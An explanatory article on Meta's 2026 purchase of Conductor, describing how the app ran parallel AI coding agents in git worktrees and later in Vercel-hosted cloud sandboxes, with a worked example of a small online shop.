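# Meta's acquisition of Conductor, an app for running AI coding agents in parallel (November 2026)

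## What did Meta buy, and what does a newcomer need to know first?

Conductor is a Mac app that lets a software developer run several AI coding agents at once, each on its own task in the same project. On 4 November 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, confirmed that it had bought the app's maker, a San Francisco startup also called Conductor. The startup's team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds Meta's AI models and products, and Meta did not disclose the price (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*). The product is closing in stages. The hosted version shut down on 20 November, and Conductor has promised new models and critical bug fixes for the Mac app until early 2027 only.

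Searches for Conductor also turn up at least three unrelated software products. One is a workflow engine written by Netflix engineers, which carries out fixed business procedures step by step, such as charging a customer, opening the account and sending a welcome email. People confuse it with tools for coding agents often enough that the makers of Bernstein, one such tool, wrote a page explaining the difference. A marketing-software company has also used the name since 2008. WeWork, the office-rental firm, merged with it in April 2018, according to the company's *We’re Growing (And Fast)* (2018), and later sold it. Google's Conductor is a plugin that makes a coding agent write a specification and a plan before it changes any code.

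### A model in a loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It can suggest a fix for a faulty program, but it cannot open the file, make the change or check that the change worked. A coding agent is a model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and test code, so it can carry out a software task by itself. The program that supplies the tools and passes text between them and the model is called a harness. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for its Claude models, and Codex is OpenAI's harness for its own models.

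Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the mechanism in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness assembles a prompt, a long text containing the developer's request, a description of the available tools and some facts about the computer, such as the current folder. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for the developer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single request from the developer.

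In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a developer types "fix the failing tests". A test is a short program that checks whether another piece of code gives the right result. The agent might run the tests, read the error message, search for the files involved, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. If a test still fails, the new error message goes into the prompt for the next attempt. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from this feedback, because test results give the model information about the real program that it could not have produced by itself.

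The model and the harness are separable. According to Bolin, Codex can send its prompts to any service that accepts the same format, so a user can use a different model with the same harness. According to Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent*, the harness manages which code the model sees, which tools it has, how commands run and how results come back. The harness also sets how often the agent stops for permission. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before every file edit and command, while in automatic mode a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. A developer with five agents in manual mode would spend the day answering permission requests, so running many agents at once depends on harnesses that can work for a while without asking.

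People run several agents at once because of two features of the loop. First, an agent that needs hundreds of tool calls leaves its user waiting, so it is natural to start another. Second, a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can be lost at that point. Using a fresh agent for each task keeps the prompts short, but unless someone connects the agents, one agent's prompt contains nothing about what another is doing.

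### A bug, a new page and one repository

A small online shop might keep its website in a folder of files containing the pages, the code for the basket, and some tests. The menu at the top of every page shows the wrong number beside the word "Basket". A customer with three identical mugs sees a 1 because the code counts different products instead of items. The owner wants to fix this and add a page that sells gift cards.

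The developer keeps the site in a repository, which is the project's files and their recorded history. Git, the version-control program that most developers use, stores that history as a series of snapshots called commits. As GitHub's *About Git* explains, commits can form several lines of development, or branches. The branch with the accepted version of the shop is usually named "main". The developer starts a branch named "fix-basket" for the bug and another named "gift-cards" for the new page. Commits on either branch don't change the other or main. When a task is done, the developer merges its branch into main, which means Git combines the changes from both branches.

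Most merges are automatic. The gift-card page is a new file and the corrected basket test is in an existing one, so Git puts both into main by itself. The menu is harder because all its links are on one line, which both tasks have to change.

| Where | The menu line |
|---|---|
| main, before either task | Home, Shop, Basket (number of products) |
| fix-basket | Home, Shop, Basket (number of items) |
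| gift-cards | Home, Shop, Gift cards, Basket (number of products) |
| What the owner wants | Home, Shop, Gift cards, Basket (number of items) |

If the developer merges fix-basket first, the merge works because nobody has changed main in the meantime. When the developer then merges gift-cards, Git finds two different new versions of the same line and stops with a merge conflict. GitHub's *Merge conflicts* explains that Git cannot safely choose which version to keep. Someone has to write the last line of the table by hand or have an agent write it. A merge conflict also occurs when one person edits a file that another has deleted.

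A merge without a conflict can still break the shop. Suppose the bug fix renames the code that counts the items in the basket, while the new gift-card page, written at the same time, uses the old name. The changes are in different files, so Git combines them without reporting a conflict, and the gift-card page fails. Only a test or someone reading the code carefully will catch the error.

This is one reason developers rarely merge straight into main. Instead, they open a pull request, a proposal to merge one branch into another. On GitHub, the website where many teams keep their repositories, the pull request shows the branch's commits, the results of automated tests and the diff, which lists every line added or removed. Colleagues comment on particular lines, the developer (or the agent) makes corrections, and somebody merges the branch once it has passed the required reviews and checks,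 as GitHub's *About pull requests* describes. If there is a merge conflict, GitHub disables the merge button until someone resolves it. Pull requests matter more with coding agents, because the review may be the first time a person reads the code.

### Two agents in one folder

Now the developer gives the basket bug to one agent and the gift-card page to another, and starts both in the shop's folder. The first problem is that a folder shows only one branch at a time. If the basket agent switches the folder to fix-basket, the files change for the gift-card agent too. Claude Code keeps the same conversation history after the switch, so the gift-card agent continues with a prompt that describes the previous branch's files.

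Leaving both agents on a single branch is worse. Both agents read the menu file. The basket agent saves the corrected count, then the gift-card agent saves its own version with the new link and the old count, which brings the bug back. Git doesn't report a merge conflict because it compares commits, and the corrected line was overwritten before anyone committed it. Harnesses offer some protection. For example, Claude Code adds a note to the prompt when a file that the model has read changes on disk, which makes the accident less likely but still possible.

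The agents also interfere with each other's tests. For example, the gift-card agent may have added a link to the menu but not yet written the page. If the basket agent then runs the tests, the one that follows every link on the site will fail. Nothing in the basket agent's prompt explains the failure, and the loop feeds the error back to the model as if the basket work had caused it. The agent may then spend its next twenty steps repairing the gift-card agent's unfinished work.

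Agents can also conflict over network ports. To try out a website, a developer runs a private copy of it on their own computer, and the browser reaches that copy through a numbered port, often 3000. Usually only one program can listen on a given port. If the basket agent has already started its copy of the shop on port 3000, the gift-card agent's copy may fail to start, or the gift-card agent may open port 3000 and test the basket agent's copy by mistake.

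Even if both agents finish, their changes are mixed together in one folder. Conductor's *Run parallel Claude Codes with worktrees and a UI* calls all this the "same-repo problem" and lists one symptom as changes that are hard to separate into clean reviews. The developer who wants to release the bug fix today and hold the gift cards until Friday has to separate the two line by line.

Git has for years had a remedy called a worktree, an extra working folder attached to the same repository, with its own branch checked out. The command `git worktree add ../shop-gift-cards -b gift-cards` makes a second shop folder next to the first, on a new branch. The two folders share one recorded history, so Git does not copy the whole repository again, and a commit made in either is available in both. An agent can then work in each folder. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* describes one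 session building a feature while a second fixes a bug. Git allows a branch to be open in only one worktree at a time, so two folders cannot add commits to the same branch unnoticed.

The menu line will still cause a conflict, but not until the merge, when Git reports it and keeps both versions. This is better than losing one of them unnoticed.

Worktrees separate files but little else. Both copies of the shop will still try to use port 3000 unless someone assigns them different ports, and if both connect to the same customer database, one agent's test orders will appear in the other's results. A new worktree also lacks any file the developer has told Git to ignore, typically the one with passwords and local settings, so the second shop may not start until someone copies that file over. The separation is not a security measure either. Conductor's *Git worktrees* states that agents on a Mac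 keep the user's own permissions wherever their folder is. Anthropic has added checks to Claude Code that block an agent in a worktree from editing the main folder.

Sometimes two agents should work in the same folder. If one writes the gift-card page and another reviews it, the reviewer needs the latest files, even if they're unfinished. Conductor's *Parallel agents* recommends sharing a folder for this kind of work, even though both agents can then edit the same file.

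### The layer above the harness

A developer can manage two worktrees by hand, with a terminal window for each. With six, it becomes hard to remember which window belongs to which branch, which agent has finished and which is still waiting for an answer. An orchestrator is software for starting, watching and reviewing several coding agents at once. According to Conductor's *Introduction*, the app gives each task its own branch, files, terminal, diff and route to a pull request, all in one window.

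The word covers tools that differ in how much they leave to the user. Bernstein takes a goal in ordinary language, splits it into subtasks, starts an agent for each, verifies the results and merges them. With Conductor, the developer sets the tasks, reads the diffs and chooses what to merge. On its hiring page, Conductor wrote that people were becoming full-time "AI-managers", claimed to have created the "AI orchestrator" as a product category, and argued that the orchestrator had the best chance of becoming those managers' main screen. The page was a recruiting pitch, and the company stood to gain if its prediction came true.

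Conductor worked only at this top level. It developed no models, as KIberblick's *Meta und OpenAI kaufen Coding-Agent-Startups* (2026) points out, and the agents it ran came from other companies. Conductor's published instructions for agents working inside the app list Claude Code, Codex, Cursor Agent and OpenCode as the four it supports. When a user asked for the basket fix, a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI wrote it, Claude Code or Codex ran the tests, and Conductor supplied the folder, the branch and the window for reading the result.

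However, the distinction between harness and orchestrator has become less clear. Claude Code can now create a worktree at the start of a session if the user adds one option to the command, and Anthropic's desktop app automatically creates one for each new session.

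## How did Conductor run several coding agents on one Mac?

Conductor organized work into workspaces, each holding one task with its branch, worktree, terminal, chat and pull request. To run three agents at once, a developer made three workspaces. The AI models ran on their makers' servers, so the Mac only had to run the harnesses, the tests and the copies of the project that the agents were changing. A large project could still put a heavy load on the Mac.

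### From new workspace to archive

The developer first added a repository to the app. Conductor's *Your first workspace* lists three ways to do this: opening a folder already on the Mac, choosing a project from GitHub, or starting a new one. The app accessed GitHub through the login in the developer's terminal.

A workspace could start from a new task, an existing branch or pull request, or an issue, which is a bug report or request on GitHub or in the task tracker Linear. For a new task, the app fetched the newest commits from GitHub and made a branch from the latest commit on main. According to Conductor's *Isolated workspaces*, it did so even when the developer's own copy of main was out of date. The new workspace therefore lacked any commits the developer had made on main but not yet sent to GitHub.

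The app then created a worktree for the branch and named its folder after a city. The folder kept that name so that agents and other programs could always find the files. When the developer opened the first chat, the app told the agent to rename the branch after the task. Early versions kept these folders inside the project. In December 2025 the company began storing them in a separate place in the user's home directory for newly added repositories, partly because, according to Conductor's *Workspace Storage Improvements, AI Response Metadata, and Slash Commands* (2025), the old location could confuse agents about where to edit.

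Next the app copied over some files that Git does not track and ran a setup script. The developer then opened a chat and picked an agent. According to Conductor's *FAQ*, the app added text to the prompt telling the model that it was running inside Conductor and what a workspace is. The developer could attach files, screenshots and logs, and leave notes for other agents in a folder called `.context`, which stayed out of the commits.

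Conductor's *Run multiple Claude Code sessions in parallel* recommends a narrow prompt that names the task, the expected outcome, the constraints and a command for checking the result. For the shop's basket bug, the prompt might be "Make the number in the menu count items, leave the design alone, and finish when `npm test` passes."

While one agent worked, the developer could switch to another workspace or leave the desk. In October 2026, Conductor added an experimental setting that let developers use its iPhone app to read chats, send messages and stop agents on the Mac.

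When an agent had finished, the developer pressed a Run button to start the changed project, then opened the diff. Conductor's *Workflow* suggests looking briefly at the running app before reading any code. Comments the developer made on lines of the diff were attached to the next message to the agent. The developer could also press a Review button to have an agent read the diff, and a Checks tab showed automated test results, colleagues' comments and remaining to-dos.

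A few of Conductor's buttons worked by sending the agent a ready-made prompt, so their results could vary with the model. "Create PR" was one of these, and users could rewrite its prompt in the settings. From 29 September 2026, Conductor merged only the code that was in the workspace. If someone had since changed the pull request on GitHub, the app blocked the merge and offered a link to merge it there.

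Finally, the developer archived the workspace. The app ran the project's clean-up script, if it had one, and deleted the worktree's folder. The developer could later restore the workspace and its chats. Developers could also drop a failed attempt by archiving it. They had nothing to undo on main, because the branch had not been merged into it.

### Why a fresh worktree does not run

A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks, so two things that the shop needs are missing.

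One is the file with passwords and local settings, usually named `.env`. It might hold the database address, the payment service key and the password for sending email. Developers tell Git to ignore this file so that they don't publish its contents with the code. The other is the installed packages, other people's software that the shop is built on. Git normally tracks only the list of packages, because the packages themselves take up a lot of space and anyone with the list can download them again.

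In its 2025 documentation, Conductor called supplying these files "the trickiest part of Conductor". In *Conductor.dev + Laravel Herd*, Sverre, a web developer who used the app, complained that every new workspace for his projects lacked settings and packages and had the wrong version of the programming language PHP. Fixing this by hand took him about five minutes each time, which would soon discourage a developer from starting a workspace for every small bug.

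Conductor had two ways of supplying files missing from a new worktree. The first, a feature called Files to copy, was for files that stay the same from one workspace to the next. It copied only files that Git ignored, since the worktree already had the rest. In late November 2026, Conductor gave this order for choosing them: a list in a file named `.worktreeinclude` in the repository, then patterns in the app's settings, then, by default, any file whose name begins with `.env`. Read literally, this means that if a team's `.worktreeinclude` listed only a security certificate, Conductor would not have copied `.env`.

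Any step that required a command went into a setup script, which the app ran in the new folder each time it created a workspace. The script usually installed packages, but it could also generate files or prepare a database. The app gave the script the location of the original project folder as `CONDUCTOR_ROOT_PATH`, so the script could fetch what it needed from there.

A setup script could also supply `.env`, either as a copy or as a link to the original file. Sverre used a link so that he could change a password once and every workspace would have the new one. But the agents then share one file, so if the gift-card agent edits `.env` to try something, it changes the settings of every other workspace and of the developer's main folder. With copies, an agent's edits affect only its own workspace, but an old password stays in every copy until someone replaces it.

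Scripts that worked in the developer's terminal could fail in Conductor because the app ran them without some of the user's personal start-up settings, which a terminal window normally loads. As a result, a program that selects the right version of a programming language might be missing. Conductor advised users to do this setup in the script itself, as Sverre's script does for Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser.

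Conductor changed where it stored these commands three times in little more than a year. In September 2025 it began keeping them in a file called `conductor.json`, so that colleagues could share them through the repository. In June 2026 it introduced a replacement, `.conductor/settings.toml` (*Repo settings, browser preview*, 2026), which it still documented on 8 November, four days after Meta confirmed the purchase. By 23 November, workspaces on the Mac no longer read either file, and the settings were back in the app.

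### Ports and Spotlight testing

Copied files and packages let each worktree run, but all the copies of the shop would still try to use port 3000. Conductor therefore reserved a block of ten ports for each workspace. It stored the first port number in `CONDUCTOR_PORT`, an environment variable, which is a named value that programs can read when they start. The developer put this variable in the command that starts the website, so each copy used a different port. The other nine ports were useful because a project often needs more than one, for instance one for the website and one for a program that sends its emails.

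This worked only if the project let the developer choose the port. Some projects have one port written into their code, or depend on a single database. For these, Conductor's *Sample settings configurations* recommends a mode called `nonconcurrent`. According to older Conductor documentation, pressing Run in that mode stopped whatever the Run button had started earlier, then launched the new copy. Agents could keep editing in all the workspaces, but the developer tested one at a time. The mode applied to the Run button, so it would not have stopped an agent from starting a second copy with its own command.

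Spotlight testing was for projects that could not run properly from a workspace folder or took too long to start there. The developer started the project once, in the original folder, and then pressed the Spotlight button in one of the workspaces. According to Conductor's *Spotlight testing*, the app then saved the workspace's current state as a temporary commit and checked out that commit in the original folder. Many web projects reload automatically when their files change, so the running shop would show the gift-card page within moments. If the developer then pressed the button in the basket workspace, the shop would show the basket fix instead. Switching Spotlight off restored the original folder to its earlier state.

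The temporary commit got around Git's rule that a branch can be open in only one worktree at a time. The gift-cards branch was already open in its workspace, so the original folder could not open it, but the folder could show a commit with the same contents.

Spotlight copied changes only from the workspace to the original folder, so the agent never saw a correction that the developer typed into the original folder. It did not copy installed packages either, so if a branch relied on a new package, someone had to install it in the original folder before the test would work. Only one workspace could be in the spotlight at a time, so the developer could not run the branches side by side. But the Mac ran one copy of the project instead of several, which could be the only practical choice for a project with many large services. The feature was experimental at first, and in May Conductor made it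 a separate setting for each repository (*Per-repo Spotlight, HTML previews*, 2026).

### Which agents, and who paid for them

Conductor's release notes of 23 October 2026, twelve days before the announcement, list Claude Code, Codex, Cursor Agent and OpenCode. Cursor Agent comes from the coding tool Cursor, and OpenCode works with models from various providers. Conductor did not list OpenCode in July. It added Meta's Muse Code and Google's Antigravity after the deal.

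Users supplied their own accounts for the agents. If a developer had already logged in to Claude Code on the Mac, Conductor used that login, whether it was through a monthly subscription or an API key, a code through which Anthropic bills for each use. On 29 September, in partnership with OpenAI, Conductor added a button that let people use their ChatGPT subscription for Codex. Cursor required an API key, and OpenCode required keys from the user's chosen model provider. A user running three different agents could therefore get three separate bills. Running three Claude Code agents on one subscription would use up its limit sooner.

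Prompts went from the Mac to the model's maker. In a privacy notice of June 2026, Conductor said that the app kept code and chat history on the user's Mac and did not intercept traffic between the Mac and the model providers. The one exception was that the app might send the first message of a chat to another AI service to generate a title, but users could switch this off.

Conductor came with its own copies of two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The company asked users not to update these themselves, in case a newer version didn't work with the app, so an improvement by Anthropic reached Conductor's users only when Conductor released it. The delay was probably short, since Conductor moved its copy of Claude Code from version 2.1.286 to 2.1.308 in three releases between 2 and 23 October.

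### Three agents on the shop

The shop's owner now wants a third change, which would let customers save a product to buy later. Since the first attempt, the developer has moved the code that counts the items in the basket out of the menu and into `basketCount`, a function, which is a named piece of code that other parts of the program can use. The basket fix no longer touches the menu line, so it can't conflict there with the link to the gift-card page.

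The shop keeps its test data in a single file, `shop.db`, which Git ignores. Before starting any agents, the developer adds a settings file to main, in the format that Conductor used at the time of the deal:

```toml
[scripts]
setup = 'cp "$CONDUCTOR_ROOT_PATH/shop.db" . && npm install'
run = 'npm run dev -- --port "$CONDUCTOR_PORT"'
run_mode = "concurrent"
```

The `setup` line copies the test data into the new workspace and installs the packages. The `run` line starts the website on the workspace's own port, and `concurrent` allows several copies to run at once. The file has no line for `.env` because the app copies it by default.

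The developer creates three workspaces and gives each to a different agent. The port numbers here are illustrative and begin with 55100, Sverre's example.

| Folder | Branch | Agent | Ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| lisbon | fix-basket | Claude Code | 55100 to 55109 |
| osaka | gift-cards | Codex | 55110 to 55119 |
| tunis | save-for-later | Cursor Agent | 55120 to 55129 |

All three agents can now edit, run tests and start the website without disturbing each other. When the developer opens port 55110 in a browser, the shop has a gift-card page. The shop on port 55100 doesn't have that page, but it counts the mugs correctly. When the Codex agent's half-written page breaks a test, the test fails only in `osaka`.

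Codex finishes first. The developer reads the diff, opens a pull request and merges it. The basket fix also merges cleanly because it changes a different file. Then GitHub reports a merge conflict on save-for-later. The Cursor agent had to change `basketCount` too, since a product saved for later should not count as being in the basket. Its workspace started from that morning's version of main, before the basket fix, and it had not been told in its prompt that another agent was rewriting the same line.

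If a customer has three identical mugs in the basket and has set one teapot aside, the menu should show 3. `lines` is the list of products, each with a quantity.

| Version | The line in `basketCount` | Menu shows |
|---|---|---|
| main, that morning | `return lines.length` | 2 |
| fix-basket | `return lines.reduce((n, l) => n + l.quantity, 0)` | 4 |
| save-for-later | `return lines.filter(l => !l.saved).length` | 1 |
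| Correct merge | `return lines.filter(l => !l.saved).reduce((n, l) => n + l.quantity, 0)` | 3 |

The fix-basket version adds up the quantities but includes the teapot, while the save-for-later version leaves out the teapot but counts the three mugs as one product. Both agents did what the developer had asked, but keeping either line gives the wrong number. Neither branch has the correct line, which would leave out the teapot and then add up the quantities.

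Conductor advised users to ask an agent to help resolve the conflict, then rerun the tests and reread the diff. If each agent wrote a test for its own task, the combined branch contains one test with three mugs and another with a product set aside. If an agent resolves the conflict by simply picking one of the two lines, one of those tests will fail, even though the diff would look tidy.

The developer could also have avoided the conflict by running both agents in one workspace, where they would have seen each other's changes, but this would have mixed two tasks in one pull request. Another option was to start save-for-later once the basket fix was in main. Conductor warned users not to give two workspaces the same large rewrite unless they were ready for merge conflicts. But this conflict was over a single line, and a developer might not have guessed that saving a teapot for later would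 involve the number in the menu.

### What the workspaces still shared

Agents on the Mac ran with their user's permissions, so the agent in `tunis` could have read the files in `lisbon`, the developer's private documents or other programs' login details. The FAQ says that agents run "without sandboxing". It adds that most users have no problems, but gives no figures, and suggests a separate computer or virtual machine for anyone who wants to be extra safe. Conductor Cloud, the company's hosted service, ran each agent in a sandbox.

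macOS offered a little protection of its own. When an agent tried to open a protected folder such as Downloads, the system asked the user for permission. The request appeared under Conductor's name, because the app had started the agent, and it confused enough people for the FAQ to include an explanation.

Shared services were a more common problem. In the shop project, each workspace has its own copy of `shop.db`, but every copy of `.env` holds the same key for the payment service, so test orders from all three agents go to the same test account. Many projects also use a database server that runs separately from the project folder. In those projects, the copied `.env` files point every workspace to the same database.

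Sverre writes that when one branch changes the structure of a shared database, for example by adding or renaming a column, code on the other branches may stop working. He therefore uses a setup script that creates a new database named after the workspace, and an archive script that deletes it. With Redis, a program that many websites use for temporary data, one workspace can clear the data of all the others, so he has each workspace prefix its entries with its own name. For projects that run their services in Docker, which packages programs into separate containers, he gives every workspace its own set of containers.

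These remedies work, but the developer has to know about each shared service and write commands for it. Conductor supplied the workspace's name and ports, but could not detect on its own that two copies of a website were writing to the same database. According to Conductor's *Testing*, the app could automate tests for only one service at a time, while large websites often consist of several services that have to run together.

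The running copies of a project also shared the Mac's memory, processor and battery. A laptop can easily run three copies of a small shop app, but three copies of a product with a dozen services might be too much. Conductor recommended Spotlight testing or its cloud service in such cases.

### Doing the same by hand

Everything that Conductor did with branches and folders is possible with ordinary commands. This is the gift-card task without the app, starting in the shop's main folder:

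| Step | By hand | In Conductor |
|---|---|---|
| Get the newest commits | `git fetch origin` | Part of creating a workspace |
| Make the branch and folder | `git worktree add ../shop-gift-cards -b gift-cards origin/main` | Part of creating a workspace |
| Copy the local settings | `cp .env ../shop-gift-cards/` | Files to copy |
| Move there and install packages | `cd ../shop-gift-cards`, then `npm install` | Setup script |
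| Start the agent | `codex` | New chat |
| Start the website | `npm run dev -- --port 3001` | Run button |
| Read the changes | `git diff origin/main` | Diff Viewer |
| Propose the merge | `git push -u origin gift-cards`, then `gh pr create` | Create PR |
| Remove the folder afterwards | `git worktree remove ../shop-gift-cards` | Archive |

None of this is difficult for a working programmer, and a short script could handle the first half, but it takes effort to repeat it for every task and choose a free port each time. Conductor's *Run Claude Code with Git worktrees* makes the same case for the app, which the company was selling. It lists the separate chats, copied files, scripts and review screen as parts that "usually become manual". Sverre, who was not selling the app, also liked it, but his experience supports a narrower claim, because creating worktrees automatically did not save him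 much until he had written the scripts that made them run.

Claude Code's own worktree option, `claude --worktree`, shortens the list. It puts the new folder inside the project, under `.claude/worktrees`, so Sverre advises adding that location to the files Git ignores. Claude Code can also divide work among several agents by itself. Anthropic explains that subagents, which a main agent starts for parts of its task, can each have a worktree. Members of an "agent team", which exchange messages directly, do not get separate worktrees, so the developer has to assign each member different files. Conductor's users could switch on agent teams too, but the Claude agents in a team shared one workspace and also had to be assigned different files.

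The built-in option covered much of what Conductor offered to someone who used only Claude Code on a project that needed little setup. Conductor was more useful to a developer who wanted to run Claude Code on the basket, Codex on the gift cards and Cursor Agent on the third task, and see all three diffs in the same window.

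## What did Conductor Cloud add?

The Mac app gave each agent its own folder, but all the agents ran on one laptop. They competed for its memory and processor, and they stopped when the developer closed the lid. Conductor Cloud moved each agent, with its copy of the project, into a small virtual machine in a data centre, where it could keep running after the laptop was closed.

Conductor's load on the laptop was an old complaint. In August 2025, a month after the app came out, Conductor titled a release "We no longer burn your CPU (hopefully)". Dodds, in *How Conductor moved parallel coding agents from the laptop to the cloud*, also describes loud fans, hot processors and agents that stopped when the lid was closed. He was writing for Vercel, the hosting company that supplied the solution, so he had a reason to emphasize the problem. But the limit is real, because the harness runs on the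 Mac, and if the Mac goes to sleep, the loop stops at whatever step it has reached.

Charlie Holtz, Conductor's co-founder and chief executive, gave another reason in an interview on a show run by the software company Mastra. Once "Fable-class" models, meaning models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Fable, could work for hours or days, it no longer made sense to run them on a laptop, according to Mastra's *Multiplayer Coding Agents in the Cloud*. This can't be the full explanation, because Conductor was already working on its cloud service in May 2026 and did not add Claude Fable 5 until 9 June. Dodds's simpler explanation, that developers wanted to run more agents for longer than their laptops could manage, fits the dates better.

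### From beta to launch

Conductor Cloud began as a beta in the spring of 2026. Conductor listed "Prepare Conductor Cloud for release" among the changes of 18 May. Three days later, Conductor's *Settings & scrolls* (2026) reported improvements to the reliability, loading and file sync of cloud workspaces, so some people were probably using them by then. Conductor did not give the beta its own release, so the exact start date is hard to determine.

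Dodds's post is also undated, but it probably describes this beta. Holtz tells him that developers currently favour GPT-5.5, and Conductor added that model on 22 April and its successor on 9 July.

Conductor then rebuilt the service around teams. It released an alpha, an early test release, on 23 July 2026, after its staff had used the new version for a few weeks, according to Conductor's *Early access multiplayer, API, background tasks, performance* (2026). The full launch on 30 July opened the service to anyone who signed up for the paid Pro plan. The old beta ended on 15 October, when the company removed its remaining workspaces and settings from personal accounts.

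On 4 November, just over three months after launch, Conductor announced that it would close the service. The company has since reversed that decision. It added "Conductor isn't shutting down. Conductor is back" to that day's release notes, and a later update removed the shutdown banner from cloud workspaces.

### One template, many machines

The design had three layers, which Conductor called the organization, the Cloud Computer and the cloud workspace. An organization was a team with its members, repositories and settings. Each organization had one Cloud Computer, a template containing the repositories, passwords and installed software that every new workspace would start with. A cloud workspace was a separate virtual machine made from that template for one task, with one repository and one branch.

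An administrator prepared the template in the settings. For the shop, this would mean choosing its GitHub repository, entering the payment service key, and writing an install script for any software the website needs, such as a database program. The administrator then pressed "Build computer". According to Conductor's *Cloud Computer*, the service copied the repositories onto a fresh machine, added the passwords, and ran the install script. If every command succeeded, the result became the active build, and new workspaces started from it. Existing workspaces kept their original environment, so a change to the template could not break a task already under way.

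A build did slow work once so that new workspaces didn't have to repeat it. Installing a database program, for example, might take minutes. Each repository also had a setup script, as on the Mac. Conductor advised teams to install packages in that script even if the build had already done so, because a colleague might have added a new package to the project since the last build.

A project that ran on the Mac could need work before it ran in the cloud. Cloud workspaces did not run the setup script in `.conductor/settings.toml`, so a team had to enter one in the organization's settings. The shop's existing script would have failed there anyway, because it copies `shop.db`, the test data, from the original folder on the developer's Mac, and a cloud machine has no such folder. The developer would need a script that generates the test data instead.

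Users could have an agent do this preparation in a special Admin workspace, where it could test the repositories, edit the scripts and start builds without asking for confirmation at each step. The agent could not change the saved passwords, and its tools could not display them. But every workspace contained the passwords as environment variables, so Conductor warned users not to ask an agent to print them.

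Each cloud workspace had eight virtual processors and 16 GB of memory, so agents in separate workspaces did not have to share memory as they did on a laptop. Conductor increased each workspace's disk space from 32 GB to 64 GB on 20 August 2026. The machines ran Linux, so they could not be used for work that requires a Mac, such as building iPhone apps with Apple's tools. Repositories had to be on GitHub.

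The machines belonged to Vercel. According to Conductor's *Cloud FAQ*, the service created a Vercel sandbox for each cloud workspace, in a data-centre region in the eastern United States. Dodds writes that Conductor, then a company of six people, compared several suppliers on how fast their sandboxes started, whether they could save snapshots of a machine, how likely the supplier was to last, and how much support it would give. Holtz had spent time at Vercel before founding Conductor.

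Holtz told Dodds that users "don't know the difference" between the cloud and the Mac. That was fair for the chat, the diff and the pull request, which looked the same in both. It was less true of everything else, and a developer would soon notice the differences.

### Closing the laptop

Suppose the developer starts the gift-card task in the cloud at 17:30. The service makes a sandbox from the active build, runs the setup script and passes the prompt to Codex. Codex now runs inside the sandbox and contacts OpenAI's servers from there. At 17:40 the developer closes the laptop. Codex keeps editing and testing until it finishes at 18:25.

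At 18:45, after 20 minutes without agent or terminal activity, the service puts the sandbox to sleep. Conductor's *Work with cloud workspaces* explains that sleep preserves files and chat history but stops running programs. When the developer opens the workspace the next morning, it wakes automatically. The new page and the whole conversation are still there, but the developer has to restart the test copy of the shop's website.

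Every sandbox also stopped after 23 hours and 50 minutes, even if an agent was mid-step, and the user then had to resend the interrupted request. So the service could run an agent overnight, but running one for the "days" Holtz spoke of required someone to come back and restart it.

Sleeping and waking workspaces caused some trouble. Conductor fixed a bug where an agent messaged in a sleeping workspace might not start until the user returned to the chat, which defeated the purpose of the service for anyone who had sent a task and walked away. It also fixed a bug that left chats permanently broken after their workspace restarted.

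To see the gift-card page, the developer had to reach a website running on a remote machine. Each copy of the shop now had its own machine, so all three could use port 3000, and the service did not supply `CONDUCTOR_PORT`. The developer started the website on port 3000 and set the app to forward that port. The app then opened a port on the Mac, such as 52143, and passed traffic between that port and port 3000 in the sandbox. The developer could then open the shop in a browser as if it were running on the Mac. Conductor removed Spotlight testing from cloud organizations, where it had no use.

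The developer could access the files in two ways. The first was SSH, a standard encrypted connection for working on another computer. Many code editors can use it, so the developer could correct a price in a familiar editor and the change would be made directly in the sandbox. The second was file sync, which kept a copy of the workspace in a folder on the Mac for programs that cannot use SSH. Changes synced only from the sandbox to the Mac, so if the developer corrected the price in the synced folder, the agent would never see the correction, and the next sync might overwrite it.

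### Several people, and other programs, in one chat

On the Mac, a chat was confined to one person's app, but Conductor Cloud let colleagues browse each other's workspaces, open one from a link, see who else was in it and write to the same agent. The shop's owner could read what Codex was doing and ask for a £25 gift card while the developer was still checking the payment code. A developer going on holiday could reassign the workspace to a colleague, who would get the full conversation along with the branch.

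Conductor promoted this as a replacement for sending each other links to pull requests. A colleague can object to an approach after ten minutes, before the agent has written a thousand lines that somebody must review. But the agent may also get contradictory instructions. The release of 23 October let agents see who had sent each message. Before that, they apparently could not tell users apart, so an argument between two colleagues would have looked like one person changing their mind.

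Members could run agents on their own subscriptions or API keys, as on the Mac. An administrator could also add a key for the whole organization, which took priority over a member's personal API key for the same agent. In shared chats, an agent sent commits to GitHub under the name of the person whose message it was answering.

Conductor Cloud launched on 30 July with an API, which let other programs control the service. A program could create a cloud workspace, send the agent a prompt and read the reply. A team might connect the API to the chat program Slack, so that a message reporting a wrong basket number would start an agent on the bug before any developer had read the message. Some early users built their own mobile apps, and others controlled their workspaces through OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people can message on WhatsApp.

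Agents could use these controls too. From 10 August, every cloud workspace came with a command-line tool that let an agent open other workspaces, start chats in them and check their progress, according to Conductor's *Stacks* (2026). A developer could therefore give one agent a large task and let it assign the parts, which brought Conductor closer to automatic orchestrators such as Bernstein. Users could switch this feature off.

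The iPhone app came last, on 2 October, about a month before the Meta announcement. Conductor had described it as "coming soon" at the launch. It let people chat with agents and merge pull requests. At first it worked only with cloud workspaces, which were available even when the user's Mac was off. A later option let people control their Mac from the phone, but the Mac had to stay awake, and Conductor could keep it awake only if it was plugged in.

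### What the two kinds of workspace had in common

| | On the Mac | In the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Own folder and branch, but the agent has the user's permissions on the Mac | Own virtual machine, with its own files, memory and ports |
| Where the code sits | On the Mac | In a sandbox hosted by Vercel |
| Where passwords sit | In files on the Mac, such as `.env` | In the organization's settings and in every workspace |
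| Where chats sit | On the Mac | On Conductor's servers |
| After the laptop closes | Files and chats remain, agents stop | Agents continue until they finish or the sandbox stops |
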